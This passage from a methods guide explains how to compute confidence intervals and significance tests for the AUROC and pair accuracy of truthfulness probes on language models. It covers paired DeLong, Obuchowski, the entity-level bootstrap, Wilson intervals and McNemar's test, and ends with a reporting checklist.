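Like the Hanley–McNeil formula, the widely used DeLong method assumes independent items. It gives each true statement a value V, the share of false statements that it outscores. Each false statement gets a value W, the share of true statements that outscore it. Ties count half, and the averages of V and W both equal AUROC. With n₁ true and n₀ false statements,

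SE² = (variance of V) / n₁ + (variance of W) / n₀.

In a fully paired set, V and W for the same entity are usually related, so the formula needs another term:

SE² = [variance of V + variance of W + 2 × covariance of V and W] / n,

where n is the number of pairs. If partners' scores are positively correlated, an entity with a high true score (and so a high V) tends to have a high false score (and so a low W). The covariance is then negative, and leaving it out makes the interval too wide.

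The two probes from the section on disagreement show how large the difference can be.

| Entity | Probe A: V | Probe A: W | Probe A: V + W | Probe B: V | Probe B: W | Probe B: V + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

For probe A, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.23, but the paired formula gives 0 because V + W is the same for every entity. The 0 makes sense because any four entities give an AUROC of exactly 0.625 if different entities' score ranges never overlap and each true statement scores higher than its false counterpart. For probe B, whose true and false scores are negatively correlated, the ordinary formula gives 0.17 and the paired formula gives 0.22. Four entities are far too few for a real test, but the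 arithmetic is the same for larger sets.

In the earlier model with an offset standard deviation of 2, the ordinary standard error for 100 pairs is about 0.039, while the correct value is about 0.014. The ordinary interval is therefore almost three times as wide as it should be.

The ordinary standard error is instead too small when an entity has several statements with the same label. Suppose 50 entities have two true statements each and another 50 have two false ones each, with the same offsets and noise. The ordinary standard error is still 0.039, but the correct one is about 0.054, because the second statement about an entity adds little new information.

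Obuchowski's method, published in 1997, handles both cases. It first calculates V and W as before, then combines them into one number for each entity:

D = (sum of V − AUROC over its true statements) / n₁ + (sum of W − AUROC over its false statements) / n₀.

When every one of m entities has both true and false statements, the standard error is

SE² = [m / (m − 1)] × sum of D².

The method sums the deviations within each entity before squaring, so deviations in opposite directions cancel and those in the same direction add up. If some entities have only one class, it applies the small-sample correction to each term separately.

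Clustering matters little when few items share an entity. One of Yen's comparisons had 67 positives from 63 entities. The 95% interval was 0.866 to 0.939 with an adjustment for shared entities and 0.863 to 0.940 without one.

### The bootstrap over entities

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data. It gives intervals for both measures, including pair accuracy with ties, without a separate formula for each. For paired data, the steps are:

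1. Draw as many entities as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include all the statements about each drawn entity, repeating them if the entity appears more than once.
3. Calculate AUROC and pair accuracy on this resampled set.
4. Repeat the first three steps about 2,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each measure as its 95% interval.

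Drawing statements instead of entities would break up the pairs and bring back the assumption of independence.

To compare two probes, the researcher scores both on each resampled set and records the difference. Li and colleagues did this by resampling groups of answers to the same prompt. Adding a model's activations to a strong baseline raised AUROC from 0.9889 to 0.9905. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.0006 to 0.0028, so even this tiny gain was distinguishable from zero. The interval can be this narrow because an unusually hard group affects both classifiers similarly.

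These intervals describe one trained probe's performance on new entities of the same kind. They leave out the variation from training the probe on different data. When Yen retrained probes on 20 different splits, the standard deviation of their AUROC was between 0.01 and 0.10, depending on the layer.

A narrow interval also doesn't show that a probe's direction is better than a random one. At layer 28, Yen's probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on the biography task, with an interval from 0.96 to 0.99. Yen then scored the same claims with 1,000 random directions, and the middle 95% of their AUROCs ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. A random direction could therefore score well, and its bootstrap interval might well exclude 0.5. After correction for testing 21 layers, only the layer 28 probe beat the random directions, and only under two of the three ways of drawing them.

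### Intervals and tests for pair accuracy

If the pairs are independent and there are no ties, pair accuracy is a simple proportion. Suppose a probe orders 90 of 100 pairs correctly. The usual interval, 0.9 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), runs from 0.84 to 0.96. The Wilson interval is more reliable near 0 and 1. With p for the observed proportion and z = 1.96, it is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

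For 90 correct pairs out of 100, the Wilson interval is (0.919 ± 0.062) / 1.038, or about 0.83 to 0.94. Its advantage over the usual interval is clearer when all 100 pairs are correct, because the usual interval then has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.96 to 1.

Results for different entities can also be correlated. If a probe scores "Morocco" too low, it may get every Moroccan city wrong. Suppose the 100 cities come from 20 countries, five from each, and the correlation between results in the same country is 0.25. The variance is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 2 times as large, so the 100 pairs are equivalent to about 50 independent ones. The interval widens to about 0.79 to 0.96. The bootstrap should then draw countries instead of cities.

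In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, each false statement uses the true attribute of another entity, which also links the two entities. If two entities swap attributes with each other, as in the earlier example of Agadir and Quito, the researcher can resample them together. If the dataset builder shuffles all the attributes at once, the links form chains, and the longest chain contains about 62% of the entities on average. That leaves too few separate groups to resample, so it is better to swap attributes within small groups when building the set.

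McNemar's test compares two probes on the same pairs. It uses only the pairs that exactly one probe orders correctly, and tests whether they split between the probes more unevenly than fair coin flips would. The two accuracies alone are not enough to judge the difference, because the p-value also depends on how many pairs the probes disagree on. Suppose the first probe orders 90 of 100 pairs correctly and the second 82. If the first is right on eight pairs that the second gets wrong, and the second is never right where the first is wrong, the exact two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.008. If instead only the first is right on 14 pairs and only the second on 6, the accuracies are the same but the p-value is 0.12.

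The test assumes that the pairs are independent. They weren't in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which asked language models whether a new record belonged to a company, showing either one or 16 of the company's existing records. When the new record belonged to a different company, showing 16 records instead of one changed 173 of one model's answers from a correct "no" to a wrong "yes", and changed only one the other way.

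McNemar's test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁰, but each company had two such records, so Han and colleagues also counted companies. The error rate rose for 126 companies, fell for one and stayed the same for 139. A sign test, which compares the 126 with the one, gave a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶. Both tests supported the same conclusion, but with a weaker effect, it could depend on whether records or companies are counted.

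### What to report

- The numbers of entities, pairs and statements in the training, validation and test sets, and how the false statements were made.
- Which entities, attributes and templates appear in more than one of these sets.
- How the layer, sign and threshold were chosen, and how many alternatives were tried.
- AUROC and pair accuracy on the same test items, with the number of tied pairs.
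- Both-correct accuracy, if the classifier will judge single statements at a fixed threshold.
- 95% intervals, the unit of resampling, and whether the probe was retrained for each resample.
- For comparisons between probes, the number of pairs that only the first ordered correctly and the number that only the second did.
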